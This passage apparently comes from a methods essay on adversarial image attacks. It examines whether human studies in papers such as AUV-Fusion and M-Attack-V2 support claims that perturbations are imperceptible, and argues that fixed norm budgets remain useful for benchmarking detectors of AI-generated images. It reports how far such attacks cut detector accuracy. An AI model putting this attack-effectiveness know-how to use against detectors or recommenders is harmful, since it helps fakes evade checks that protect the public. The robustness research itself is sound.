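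The claim that a change goes unnoticed in ordinary use is the hardest to test, but not always the hardest to satisfy. If forewarned observers can't find a change, people who aren't looking for it will almost certainly miss it under the same viewing conditions. But an attack that fails the forewarned test can still go unnoticed in practice, because someone scrolling past a holiday photo may miss grain that a suspicious moderator would catch.

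*AUV-Fusion* (2025), a paper on attacking shopping recommendations through product pictures, shows how difficult it is to imitate ordinary use. Participants saw each pair of images for 5 seconds, to match how long shoppers typically look at a product. But unlike shoppers, they saw two copies of the same product picture and did practice trials first. The short display makes changes harder to spot, while the pairing and practice make them easier, so it is hard to tell from the result how often real shoppers would notice the changes.

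A more realistic test would give people a shopping task on a page with one attacked picture among many, then ask whether any picture looked wrong. Half of the participants would see the same page with only clean pictures. This comparison is needed because people also complain about ordinary photos, as the false alarms in the studies of forewarned observers show.

### Applying the ladder to M-Attack-V2

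The M-Attack-V2 paper concludes that 58% of its 16-level images pass a human check. Its data support the claim that the change is bounded, but not that forewarned observers can't detect it, because people flagged attacked images 40 percentage points more often than clean ones. At 8 levels the gap was 20.5 points. The study didn't set a margin in advance for how small a gap would count as undetectable, but no reasonable margin would be that wide. The researchers told participants to look for perturbations, so the study didn't directly test whether people notice them in ordinary use.

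A sentence that stays within the data would be:

Viewers who look for perturbations can detect some of them. At a budget of 16 levels, observers flagged 42% of attacked images and 2% of clean ones. At 8 levels, the figures were 27.4% and 6.9%.

This is less striking than "58% pass", but it includes the false alarms, which readers need to work out how well people could see the changes.

### Why fixed budgets are still useful

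Budgets are still worth using. Shirian and colleagues note that norm bounds make comparisons between attacks and models reproducible. Two laboratories that subtract the same pair of files get the same answer, but two panels of observers may disagree, as the detection rates of 27% and over 80% at 8 levels show. If a robustness test depended on what people could see, its results would change with the panel, the instructions and the screen.

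Relying on budgets also takes less time than having people check the images. Eddoubi and colleagues released 216,000 attacked images at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels. Their ensemble attack, which targets several detectors at once, took 8 hours on one graphics processor, and testing a new detector on the images takes less than an hour. At 7 seconds per image, a typical pace in SCOOTER, one person would need 420 hours to look at each image once.

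The images are fixed, so every developer faces the same test. DDA, a recent detector, had an AUC of 0.93 on clean images and 0.34 on the 16-level images, which is worse than guessing. A simple detector built on DINOv2 fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A fixed budget also allows a fair control. In a separate test on the detectors used to build the dataset, random noise limited to the same budgets lowered the AUC by 10% to 16%, while the attack lowered it by 65% to 87%. Most of the damage therefore comes from the attack's calculations rather than from noise in general.

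When testing a defence, having a defined set of images matters more than keeping the changes invisible. A defence that resists every change of up to 8 levels also resists the invisible changes within that limit, so including visible ones only makes the test stricter. In some settings, visibility hardly matters. People who see an AI-generated news photo have no original to compare it with, and a little grain may not make them doubt it. Eddoubi and colleagues cite a fake image from 2023 that affected the stock market even though people quickly exposed it.

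A defence's failure at 32 levels is weaker evidence than its success, because the attack may have succeeded only through changes that anyone would notice. A defence paper should therefore also report small budgets, where the changes are more likely to escape attention. Success is limited evidence too, since a norm budget leaves out recolouring, small rotations and other changes that an attacker could use. Eddoubi and colleagues similarly say that a detector that fails their benchmark is not robust, but one that passes may still fall to an attack designed for that detector.

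A defence paper can say that its method keeps 80.6% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 4 levels, and leave out the word "imperceptible".
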